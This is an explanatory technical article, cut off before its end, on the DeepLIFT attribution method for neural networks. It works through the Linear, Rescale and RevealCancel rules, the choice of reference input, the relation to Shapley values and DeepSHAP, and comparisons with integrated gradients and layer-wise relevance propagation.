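# DeepLIFT: attributing neural network outputs by comparing activations to a reference

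## What does DeepLIFT compute, and why does it need a reference?

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single prediction of a trained neural network. It assigns each feature of the input, such as a pixel in an image or a letter in a DNA sequence, a number for how much it contributed to the output. DeepLIFT runs the network on the input and on a second input, called the reference, then attributes the difference between the two outputs to the features that differ between the two inputs.

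Avanti Shrikumar, Peyton Greenside and Anshul Kundaje developed DeepLIFT at Stanford. They posted a first version as a preprint in 2016, with Anna Shcherbina as a fourth author. The standard account is the revised paper, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), presented that August at the machine-learning conference ICML. The preprint already had the two main rules, Linear and Rescale. The 2017 paper added a third, RevealCancel, for influences that cancel one another.

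A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The output of this function is the neuron's activation, and the activations of the last layer are the network's prediction. A very common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns a sum s into max(0, s), so positive sums stay the same and negative sums become zero.

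The gradient is the usual measure of how an output depends on its inputs. It consists of the output's derivatives with respect to each input feature. Backpropagation computes it in one pass from the output back to the inputs, multiplying local derivatives by the chain rule. DeepLIFT uses the same structure.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a baseline x′ (their word for the reference), an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to the prediction F(x). This definition doesn't specify what "contribution" means, and attribution methods differ in how they define it. For a linear model, the obvious choice is the coefficient times the value. If F = 3x₁ + 2x₂ and the input is (1, 4), the first feature contributes 3 and the second 8. In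 a deep network, the gradient is the natural substitute for the coefficients, so a reasonable first attempt is gradient×input, which multiplies each input feature by the derivative of F with respect to that feature.

### Where gradients go wrong

Shrikumar and colleagues motivated DeepLIFT with two tiny networks on which gradients mislead. One has two inputs and computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂).

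The output is 0 when both inputs are 0. It rises with i₁ + i₂, reaches 1 when the sum reaches 1, and stays there for any larger sum. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, this is logical OR. When i₁ = i₂ = 1, a small change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both derivatives are 0. Gradient×input therefore gives both inputs a score of 0 even though only they could have raised the output from 0 to 1, a failure called the saturation problem.

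Switching features off one at a time and rerunning the network does no better here. If i₁ is set to 0 while i₂ stays at 1, the output is still 1, and the same is true if i₂ is switched off instead. Shrikumar points out in *Understanding Genome Regulation with Interpretable Deep Learning* that a perturbation method has to change inputs in combination to get past saturation, which takes more computation. There are 2ⁿ subsets of n features. Even changing one letter of a DNA sequence at a time takes many forward passes. *Tutorial A3* for tangermeme, a software package for DNA models, counts three per letter, or 6,000 for a sequence of 2,000 letters.

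The other small network is one neuron with a bias of −10, y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 12 the output is 2 and the derivative is 1, so gradient×input gives x a score of 12. The scores add up to the output only if the bias is given −10, but the bias is a constant of the network, not part of the input. The score also jumps from 0 at x = 9.99 to 10.01 at x = 10.01, although the output rises only from 0 to 0.01. This is the thresholding problem. With a reference of x = 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 2 at x = 12 and 0.01 at x = 10.01, which matches the output's increase from the reference in each case.

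How often the saturation and threshold problems occur depends on the network and the data. On a classifier of handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues found that gradient×input did about as well as integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path of inputs and so handles the saturation example. They inferred that neither problem is common on those images. On simulated DNA, the threshold problem did appear, and gradient×input gave too much weight to weak matches to a binding pattern.

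### Differences from a reference

Both failures come from looking at the network at only one point. The output is flat around i₁ = i₂ = 1, so a derivative there doesn't show that the output rose as the inputs increased toward that point. DeepLIFT compares the network's activations at two points, the actual input and a reference input.

Another reason for using a reference has little to do with calculus. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that when people blame an outcome on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what happens when the cause is absent. A network's input can't be absent, because every pixel must hold some number, and even 0 is a value (black, in many images). Someone therefore has to choose an input to represent absence, and that input is the reference.

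Run the reference through the network, and every neuron has two activations: x on the actual input and x⁰ on the reference. Its difference-from-reference is Δx = x − x⁰. Take a target neuron t, usually an output, and a set of neurons x₁, …, xₙ that together suffice to compute t, such as the input layer or any full layer in between. DeepLIFT gives each of them a contribution score C(xᵢ, t), under the condition

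C(x₁, t) + C(x₂, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this property summation-to-delta; it is also known as completeness. It allows a neuron to have a nonzero score where the derivative is zero. It also means that a feature with a negative score moved the output below its reference value, according to the question-and-answer section of their code repository, Kundaje Lab's *DeepLIFT*. The method treats only features with scores near 0 as unimportant.

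Summation-to-delta fixes only the sum of the contributions, so a method that assigned all of Δt to x₁ would satisfy it. DeepLIFT divides Δt among the inputs by applying a local rule for each kind of neuron and chaining these rules together.

The chaining works through multipliers. The multiplier of x for t is the contribution per unit of difference,

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx.

It plays the part of a derivative, with finite changes in place of infinitesimal ones. Suppose the inputs xᵢ feed a hidden layer of neurons yⱼ, which in turn feed t. DeepLIFT sets

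m(xᵢ, t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t).

For derivatives the corresponding formula is a theorem. For multipliers it is a definition, so one has to check that it respects summation-to-delta. Assume that the property holds for each step separately: the contributions of the xᵢ to yⱼ add up to Δyⱼ, and those of the yⱼ to t add up to Δt. Then

Σᵢ C(xᵢ, t) = Σᵢ Δxᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) Σᵢ Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, yⱼ)

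= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ

= Δt.

The second line only changes the order of summation, and the third uses the assumption about yⱼ. Repeating the argument extends it to any number of layers, so if every local rule conserves its own difference, the scores at the input add up to the difference at the output.

### The Linear and Rescale rules

The Linear rule covers the weighted sums, in fully connected and convolutional layers alike. If y = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, then Δy = w₁Δx₁ + … + wₙΔxₙ, because the bias b is the same in both runs and drops out. Each input gets its own term:

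C(xᵢ, y) = wᵢΔxᵢ, so m(xᵢ, y) = wᵢ.

The multiplier is the weight, as in ordinary backpropagation. This is why DeepLIFT never has to assign a score to a bias.

The Rescale rule covers nonlinear functions of a single input, y = f(x), such as ReLU or the sigmoid. There is only one input to credit, so it receives everything:

C(x, y) = Δy, so m(x, y) = Δy / Δx.

For a ReLU, this can differ from the derivative only when the neuron is on in one run and off in the other. Let s be the sum entering the ReLU on the actual input and s⁰ the sum on the reference.

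| Reference run | Actual run | Derivative | Rescale multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | on | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 0 | s⁰ / (s⁰ − s) |
| off | on | 1 | s / (s − s⁰) |

The third row is saturation, where the derivative is 0 and the multiplier is positive. The fourth is thresholding, where the derivative is 1 and the multiplier is smaller. In the thresholding example, s = 2 and s⁰ = −10, so the multiplier is 2/12 and x scores 12 × 2/12 = 2. With these rules, DeepLIFT's scores differ from the gradient times (input − reference) only if at least one ReLU in the network changes state between the two runs.

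The ratio Δy/Δx is undefined when Δx is zero and numerically unstable when Δx is close to zero. As x approaches x⁰, the ratio approaches the derivative of f at x⁰, if it exists, so implementations use the derivative there. Captum's *DeepLift*, a PyTorch implementation, switches to the derivative below a default threshold of 10⁻¹⁰, while the code in tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations* switches below 10⁻⁶.

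Switching to the derivative can change the individual scores without changing their total. Suppose h = ReLU(1 + x₁ − x₂), with a zero reference and x₁ = x₂ = 5. The two changes cancel, so the ReLU's input is 1 in both runs and Δh = 0. The derivative of the ReLU at 1 is 1, so the scores are 5 and −5. If the bias were −1, the derivative would be 0 and so would both scores. In both cases, the scores sum to Δh = 0, as required.

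### A worked backward pass

The network in the saturation example computes a weighted sum s = 1 − i₁ − i₂, applies a ReLU to get h = ReLU(s), and outputs y = 1 − h. The input is (1, 1) and the reference is (0, 0).

Two forward passes give the second and third columns of the table, and subtraction gives the fourth. The backward pass then fills in the multipliers from the bottom row up. The output's multiplier for itself is 1. The hidden unit h has weight −1 in y, so the Linear rule gives it a multiplier of −1. At the ReLU, Δh/Δs = (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, so the chain rule gives s a multiplier of 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5. Each input has weight −1 in s, so its multiplier is (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.5. Multiplying each input's multiplier by its difference from the reference gives its contribution.

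| Neuron | Actual | Reference | Δ | Multiplier for y | Contribution to Δy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| i₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s | −1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| h | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each input gets a score of 0.5, and the contributions add up to Δy = 1 at every layer. Ordinary backpropagation would follow the same steps but use the ReLU's derivative at s = −1, which is 0, where Rescale uses 0.5, so every gradient upstream of the ReLU would also be 0.

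The split is even because the inputs are equal. With i₁ = 1 and i₂ = 3, the output is still 1, but Δs is −4, so the ReLU's multiplier is 0.25 and the scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The rules divide credit in proportion to each input's weighted change, even though either input alone would have saturated the output.

DeepLIFT can be implemented as a small change to automatic differentiation. Captum puts the input and the reference in one batch, so a single call runs both forward passes. During the backward pass, it replaces the derivative of each nonlinear layer with Δoutput/Δinput and leaves linear layers unchanged. It then multiplies the result by (input − reference). One backward pass scores every feature for one output, so scoring several outputs takes a separate pass for each.

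Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest of several values, need separate treatment because they have more than one input. The 2017 paper left open how best to handle them. If a pooling window's maximum is higher in the actual run than in the reference run, Captum gives all the credit for that window to the position that held the maximum in the actual run. If the maximum is lower, all the credit goes to the position that held it in the reference run.

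Summation-to-delta can also be used to test for bugs. The sum of the scores minus the difference between the two outputs should be zero, up to rounding error. Captum and tangermeme both report this quantity as the "convergence delta", although DeepLIFT doesn't iterate or converge. According to tangermeme, values around 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ are normal on a CPU, and around 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ on a GPU.

Much larger values usually mean that the software has treated a nonlinear step as linear. tangermeme includes an example with a model of where the protein GATA2 binds to DNA. The discrepancies ranged from 0.66 to 1.40 when a custom layer at the end of the network was missing from the package's list of nonlinear operations, and fell to about 10⁻⁷ when the layer was added. Small discrepancies show that the code conserves the total, but they are not evidence that it has assigned the total to the right features.

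### Which output to explain

Classifiers usually end in a function that turns raw scores, or logits, into probabilities. For a yes-or-no question this is the sigmoid, σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Shrikumar and colleagues advise computing contributions to the logit rather than the probability, for a reason that follows from summation-to-delta.

Let the output be o = σ(x₁ + x₂), with both references at 0, so that the reference output is σ(0) = 0.5. If x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and x₁ gets the whole difference from the reference, Δo = 0.5. If x₁ = x₂ = 100, the output is again almost exactly 1 (the paper mistakenly says "close to 0"), and each input gets 0.25. The contribution of x₁ to the logit has doubled from 50 to 100, but its score has halved, because the output cannot go above 1 and so the scores cannot total more than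 0.5. Comparing the scores in the two cases would therefore be misleading. If the scores are computed on the logit instead, x₁ gets 50 in the first case, and x₁ and x₂ get 100 each in the second.

The DeepLIFT paper advises applying the method to the layer before the one that outputs class probabilities, but software does not always enforce this. The example in Captum's documentation applies DeepLIFT to an image classifier that returns probabilities, so a user who wants to follow the paper's advice has to choose the earlier layer themselves.

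With more than two classes the final function is usually the softmax, which exponentiates the logits and divides by their total so that the probabilities sum to 1. Stopping at the logits then creates a new difficulty. A feature that raises every logit by 3 does not change any probability, yet it would score 3 for every class. The remedy in the paper is to subtract the mean contribution over all n classes:

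C′(x, cᵢ) = C(x, cᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ C(x, cⱼ).

The adjustment subtracts a pixel's average contribution across the classes from its contribution to each class. A pixel that contributes 4, 1 and 1 to the logits of three classes ends up with 2, −1 and −1, and one that contributes 3 to each ends up with zeros. This is legitimate because subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the softmax output. Kundaje Lab suggests centring the weights that feed the softmax before running DeepLIFT, which is an efficient way to get the same effect.

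### Choosing the reference

DeepLIFT's rules don't specify which reference to use, and the scores have meaning only relative to that choice. In the saturation example, if the reference is (1, 0) instead of (0, 0), the output is 1 for both the input and the reference, so there is no difference to explain and both features score 0. A feature that has the same value in the input and the reference always scores 0, whatever its role in the network.

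Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking what we want to measure differences against. For handwritten digits, they used an image of all zeros, because zero is the background and the goal is to explain the strokes. For DNA, where no letter is a natural blank, they used the average letter frequencies or shuffled sequences. Kundaje Lab says the reference should scramble the properties of interest and keep the rest. They also recommend running the network on a candidate reference to check that the output is as expected. Sundararajan and colleagues look for an input with a neutral prediction, meaning a score near zero, because the attributions then divide up the output itself.

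These heuristics can lead to different inputs. If the user supplies no reference, Captum uses zeros, which may not be a sensible blank for the data. Kundaje Lab describes the search for optimal references as an open problem. One reason, according to tangermeme's tutorial, is that there is no clear way to evaluate one reference against another.

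## What does RevealCancel add, and are the scores Shapley values?

Even with a sensible reference, the Rescale rule can divide the credit in a misleading way. Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network that outputs the smaller of two numbers:

o = min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂).

If i₁ = 5 and i₂ = 3, with both references at 0, the output is 3. The ReLU receives 5 − 3 = 2 and outputs 2, so its Rescale multiplier is 2/2 = 1. Through the ReLU, i₁ contributes −5 to the output and i₂ contributes 3. i₁ also contributes 5 directly, so its total contribution is 0 and i₂ accounts for the full output of 3.

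Neither input can raise the output alone, since min(5, 0) and min(0, 3) are both 0. A score of 0 for i₁ hides the output's dependence on both inputs. Gradient×input gives the same split, and so do integrated gradients, because i₂ is smaller all along the straight path from (0, 0) to (5, 3). The split is reasonable in that i₂ limits the output at this point, but a plain gradient already shows this.

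### Keeping positive and negative influences apart

RevealCancel, the third DeepLIFT rule, treats the influences that push a neuron up separately from those that push it down. Let x be the sum that enters a nonlinearity y = f(x). Its difference-from-reference Δx consists of terms wᵢΔxᵢ. Call the total of the positive terms Δx⁺ and the total of the negative terms Δx⁻. Rescale uses only the net change, Δx⁺ + Δx⁻. RevealCancel works out how much each group changes the output, once without the other group and once with it, and takes the average:

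Δy⁺ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻ + Δx⁺) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁻)]

Δy⁻ = ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰)] + ½[f(x⁰ + Δx⁺ + Δx⁻) − f(x⁰ + Δx⁺)]

Adding the two lines cancels everything except f(x⁰ + Δx) − f(x⁰), so Δy⁺ + Δy⁻ = Δy and summation-to-delta still holds. Each group has its own multiplier, Δy⁺/Δx⁺ or Δy⁻/Δx⁻.

In the min network, Δx⁺ = 5 comes from i₁ and Δx⁻ = −3 comes from i₂. With f = ReLU and x⁰ = 0,

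Δy⁺ = ½(5 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 3.5

Δy⁻ = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 5) = −1.5.

The ReLU enters the output with a minus sign, so i₁ scores 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ also scores 1.5. In general, each input gets half of min(i₁, i₂).

In a deeper network, the next layer receives Δy⁺ and Δy⁻ as the two parts of that neuron's difference. These parts can cancel exactly, leaving a difference of 0. A multiplier of 0 would then satisfy summation-to-delta, but it would discard both parts. The Linear rule avoids this by splitting the neuron's weight equally between its multipliers for the positive and negative groups in the next layer's sum.

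### The Shapley value

The averaging in RevealCancel comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the payoff of a joint effort among the players: add the players one at a time, note how much each one adds to the payoff, and average over all the orders in which they could join. For a model f with n features, let f(S) be the output when the features in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. The Shapley value of feature i is

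φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that don't contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

In the min example, the two inputs can change in only two orders. If i₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until i₂ raises it to 3, so i₂ gets credit for all 3. If i₂ changes first, i₁ gets that credit. Each input's average is 1.5, which matches RevealCancel.

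Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give a reason to prefer this division over others. Among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature effects, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature scores 0, and the method is consistent. Consistency means that a feature's score doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before in every combination. DeepLIFT has the first two properties but can violate consistency.

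RevealCancel computes exact Shapley values for two players, the positive group and the negative group. It then divides each group's share among its members in proportion to their terms. In the min network each group has one member, so the scores equal the inputs' Shapley values. With three inputs, they can differ. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃) with zero references, the output at (1, 3, 2) is 2, and the three methods divide it as follows.

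| Input | Rescale | RevealCancel | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| x₂ = 3 | 3 | 2.25 | 2.33 |
| x₃ = 2 | −2 | −1 | −1.17 |

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, describe a family of rules in which Rescale puts all of a neuron's inputs in one group and RevealCancel puts them in two. More groups would bring the scores closer to the Shapley values, but the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of groups. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, tested the rules on ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100). A modified RevealCancel came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and modestly closer than the original RevealCancel.

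### When Rescale is the better choice

Users don't always want scores that are closer to Shapley values. For example, with x₁ = x₂ = 5 and zero references, the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) outputs 0 for both the actual input and the reference, so Rescale gives x₁ and x₂ scores of 0. RevealCancel gives them 2 and −2, because x₁ would have switched the neuron on if x₂ had stayed at 0.

Whether those scores are informative depends on what the neuron does. If it detects a pattern and has a threshold to ignore partial matches, inputs that fail to reach the threshold are noise, and Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to score them 0. For their simulated DNA task, they therefore used Rescale in the convolutional layers, which act roughly as pattern detectors, and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer above.

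### Turning one digit into another

For images they found the opposite, and used RevealCancel throughout. The test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a convolutional network that classified them with 99.2% accuracy. They looked for the pixels whose removal would turn one digit into another. To turn an 8 into a 3, for example, they subtracted each pixel's score for class 3 from its score for class 8 and ranked the pixels by the difference. They then erased the top pixels with a positive difference, up to 157 of the 784 (20%), and measured how far the log-odds moved from 8 towards 3.

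Across 1,000 images of the original digit, RevealCancel produced larger shifts than the other backpropagation methods. Using Rescale on some layers made the results worse. Integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient×input, and its results changed little when the number of steps along the path rose from 5 to 10. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, separated the classes poorly.

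The value that replaces an erased pixel can influence such comparisons. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that, for a linear model, gradient×input and integrated gradients get the best possible deletion score when zeros replace the pixels, while plain gradients do best when the replacement is uniform noise. On MNIST, an erased pixel becomes background, which is also the zero reference that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and (implicitly) gradient×input all used. This shared advantage can't explain why RevealCancel beat integrated gradients and gradient×input, but it makes the comparison with guided backpropagation, which has no reference, less informative.

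Lundberg and Lee repeated the 8-to-3 test with the same network. The 2017 version of DeepLIFT did better than the 2016 version. They took this as support for bringing the scores closer to Shapley values, but they used only 20 images.

### Why chaining breaks the match

The comparison so far covers only one neuron. DeepLIFT applies a chain rule across many neurons, and Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019) point out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm* that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for Shapley values.

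Let s = x₁ + x₂ and y = ReLU(s − 2), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and zero references. The output is 1. The scores within each step are exact Shapley values. In the sum, x₁ contributes 1 and x₂ contributes 2, and the ReLU has only one input. The multiplier for s is 1/3, so chaining the steps gives scores of 1/3 and 2/3. RevealCancel gives the same scores because both terms are positive. But neither input alone produces any output, so the Shapley values of the whole function are 1/2 and 1/2.

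The multiplier of 1/3 is the average slope of the ReLU as s goes from 0 to 3, and the chain rule applies it to every part of that change. The actual slope is 0 until s reaches 2 and 1 afterwards, so what an input adds depends on which inputs have already changed. Measuring this requires running the function on combinations where only some inputs have changed, and DeepLIFT avoids that extra computation.

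Another problem is that local Shapley values in deeper layers treat the hidden neurons as separate players, each of which can be on while the others are off. If two hidden neurons both depend only on x₁, they always change together, but the local calculation includes combinations that no choice of features would produce. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), which extends DeepLIFT to an image model that multiplies activations together, has the same limit. Its rules give exact Shapley values for each product, but the paper states that the full explanation is not a Shapley attribution of the network.

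None of this arises in a fully linear network. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and gradient×input all give exact Shapley values in such a network when the reference is zero.

For nonlinear networks, the size of the error has to be measured, and Ancona and colleagues did this on three tasks. They compared each method's scores with the Shapley values by average error and by how well the feature rankings agreed.

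- The smallest network predicted the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features: age, sex and 16 measurements of the voice. With 18 features there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 subsets, few enough to run them all, and they did so for 100 patients' records.
- For DNA sequences of 200 letters the exact calculation is out of reach, so they estimated the Shapley values by sampling, with about 800,000 iterations for each of 50 sequences.
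- For 50 MNIST images they again used sampling, with 6 million evaluations in all.

Their own method replaces activations with probability distributions. It needs many more passes than DeepLIFT but came closer to the Shapley values on all three tasks. On the DNA task, the mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel was the most accurate of the backpropagation methods. They call the backpropagation methods "fast but coarse" approximations. That seems fair, since DeepLIFT needs two forward passes and one backward pass, while the exact calculation for 18 features needs a quarter of a million evaluations.

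### DeepSHAP: from one reference to many

The Shapley values above depend on a single reference. Lundberg and Lee's framework, SHAP, instead treats an absent feature's value as unknown, so f(S) is the model's expected output given only the features in S. They proposed DeepSHAP to approximate the resulting Shapley values for neural networks with less computation. It passes DeepLIFT-style multipliers backward from a reference equal to the average input. They acknowledged that this shortcut assumes independent features and a linear model.

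They also replaced some of DeepLIFT's local rules with Shapley values, notably the rule for the maximum function, which the DeepLIFT paper had left open. Suppose three men earn $5 because the best of them answered 5 questions, while the others answered 4 and 0. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. When 52 people were asked to divide the money, their most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values than to DeepLIFT's scores. This is evidence about how people think credit should be shared, but weaker evidence about whether a score describes a network correctly.

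Replacing several references with their average is a mistake for nonlinear models. Let f(x) = ReLU(x − 2), with x = 5 and two equally likely references, 0 and 4. The outputs on the references are 0 and 2, so the expected output is 1. Since f(5) = 3, the score for x should be 3 − 1 = 2. But the average reference is 2, where the output is 0, so using it gives x a score of 3.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom had written the SHAP paper, proved that the right procedure is to compute the scores for each reference separately and then average them:

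φᵢ(x) = (1/|D|) Σ φᵢ(x, r),

where r runs over a set D of references, usually a sample of the training data. In the example this gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The scores now add up to f(x) minus the average output over D. The proof assumes that the values for the absent features come from the reference, whatever the values of the features that are present. It also concerns exact Shapley values. DeepSHAP puts DeepLIFT scores in their place, so averaging corrects the treatment of the reference but leaves the chaining error. Shrikumar and colleagues had already averaged over shuffled DNA sequences as a heuristic.

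Chen and colleagues also extended the Rescale rule beyond neural networks. Suppose a bank's model uses a credit score produced by another company's model. The bank first calculates how much the credit score contributed to its decision relative to a reference applicant. The company then divides this contribution by the difference between the two applicants' credit scores and uses the resulting multiplier to distribute the contribution among its own features. This generalised rescale rule works with any attribution method whose scores add up, so it can explain combinations of neural networks and decision trees. The bank and the company don't have to show each other their models, but they must use the same reference applicants. In a simulation with real credit applications, the rule's attributions did about as well as those of the best general-purpose methods when Chen and colleagues removed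 the top five features, and took a small fraction of the time to compute.

### What the comparison group changes

With many references, the choice of D matters as much as the choice of a single reference. Chen and colleagues illustrated this with an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They explained its output for three pictures of black objects: a plane, a horse and an ostrich. With one all-black reference, the dark pixels got very little credit, because a black pixel doesn't differ from a black reference. The dark pixels got a large share when the references were 1,000 random training images, and Chen and colleagues judged this result more sensible by eye.

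Their mortality model better illustrates why nobody can settle the choice of reference by arithmetic alone. The network uses data from a US health survey to predict whether a person will die within fifteen years. When a 74-year-old man is compared with 1,000 people from the general population, age and sex dominate the explanation of his prediction. When he is compared with 1,000 men over 60, the explanation of the same prediction changes: sex has no effect, age matters less, and his physical activity matters much more, because he is more active than most men of his age.

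Chen and colleagues suggest grouping people by traits they can't change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person with their own group. When they replaced the top-ranked features of older men with the average for older men, scores based on that group predicted the effect much better than scores based on the general population. The replacement values came from the same group, so the test confirms that the scores work for comparisons with older men, but it doesn't show that older men are the right group to compare with.

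A reference can also be an input that could not exist. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, studied classifiers that detect attacks in records of network traffic. An all-zero record is invalid because it has no network protocol, so they replaced that reference with a real training example close to the classifier's decision threshold. Averaged over four datasets, DeepLIFT's faithfulness, measured as the correlation between scores and the effect of replacing top features, rose from 0.51 to 0.54. DeepLIFT moved ahead of integrated gradients mostly because the latter fell from 0.57 to 0.43, under new settings that also changed its path.

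*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) also recommends references on the decision boundary, because the network favours no class there. The paper develops its search procedure for integrated gradients and tests it on synthetic data. In medical data, zero may be a real category. The model in *Exploratory deep-learning-driven early risk stratification of significant neurological injury* has clinical variables like this, so an all-zero reference would have compared every child with a particular type of patient. The researchers used DeepSHAP with a sample of real patients as the reference.

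Sampling the references makes the scores depend partly on chance. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* compared feature rankings computed with different sets of 30 randomly chosen cases. It reports an average rank correlation of only 0.592, with about six features shared between the top-ten lists. That study used a sampling version of SHAP on a rule-based model, so the figures may not apply to DeepSHAP, but the remedy of using more references and repeating the calculation still applies.

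### Which rules the software implements

Kundaje Lab's original DeepLIFT package offers both rules. Its default for genomics uses Rescale in convolutional layers and RevealCancel in fully connected ones. Captum supports only Rescale. Its separate DeepLiftShap method averages Rescale scores over several references, and *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) used it with 40 training samples as references. The SHAP package's DeepExplainer also averages Rescale scores over a background set, and *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition* gives the formula for 200 samples. With a single reference of zero, Captum and DeepExplainer would both give the min network's inputs scores of 0 and 3.

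## How does DeepLIFT differ from integrated gradients and LRP, and does it reflect the network?

The Rescale rule computes an average slope for each nonlinearity and multiplies these slopes together. Integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network instead. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed this method in the same year as the full DeepLIFT paper. It moves the input in a straight line from the reference x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies each feature's total change by its average derivative along the line:

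IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α is the fraction of the line already covered. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), so summation-to-delta holds here too. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5%, and each point takes a separate gradient computation. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass per reference.

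Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT's Rescale rule agree exactly if a network has a single layer of nonlinearities and a linear output. As the input moves in a straight line from the reference, the sum s entering each nonlinearity changes at a constant rate, so the average of f′ along the path is Δf/Δs, which is the Rescale multiplier. The two methods can differ only when one nonlinearity feeds another.

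Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, has no explicit reference. It starts with the output's value and distributes that value backward, layer by layer. Under its ε-rule, neuron j passes its relevance rⱼ to its inputs in proportion to their weighted activations zⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢxᵢ:

rᵢ = Σⱼ zⱼᵢ / (zⱼ + ε·sign(zⱼ)) · rⱼ.

Here zⱼ is the total input to neuron j, including its bias, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The bias receives a share of the relevance, so the input scores may not add up to the output. In the earlier thresholding example, the input gets 12 and the bias gets −10, which matches gradient×input.

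### One formula for the backward pass

In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that this match follows from how both methods modify the gradient. A gradient is a sum over all paths from an input to the output, where each path contributes the product of its weights and the derivatives at its nonlinearities. The ε-rule and Rescale both keep this structure but replace each derivative f′(z) with a ratio.

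| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | f′(z) | x |
| ε-LRP | f(z) / z | x |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z⁰)) / (z − z⁰) | x − x⁰ |

For a ReLU, f(z)/z is 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off, the same as the derivative. So in a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, ε-LRP is the same as gradient×input and has the same problems with saturation and thresholds. If the network has no biases and f(0) = 0, as with ReLU and tanh, a zero reference sets every neuron to 0. The DeepLIFT ratio then becomes f(z)/z, so DeepLIFT gives the same attributions as ε-LRP. In a ReLU network without biases, integrated gradients also gives these attributions, because scaling the input up from zero never switches a neuron on or off.

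ε-LRP breaks down with the sigmoid. It uses the ratio σ(z)/z in place of the slope, and because σ(0) = 0.5, that ratio is about 50 at z = 0.01, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that the scores then concentrate on a few features. DeepLIFT avoids this because it divides the change in the sigmoid's output from its reference value by the change in its input.

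### How closely do the methods agree in practice?

Ancona and colleagues devised a test called Sensitivity-n to compare the methods on trained networks. It sets n features to zero and checks whether the output falls by the sum of their scores. When n is the total number of features, this is summation-to-delta with a zero reference. For smaller n, from 1 to about 80% of the features, they drew 100 random subsets per input and correlated the summed scores with the change in output. They averaged the results over a thousand inputs from each dataset.

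The models were:

- fully connected and convolutional networks for MNIST digits, with four different activation functions
- a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 photographs
- Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, on ImageNet
- two classifiers of film reviews, one a shallow network and the other an LSTM, which reads a text word by word and multiplies activations together to control what it remembers.

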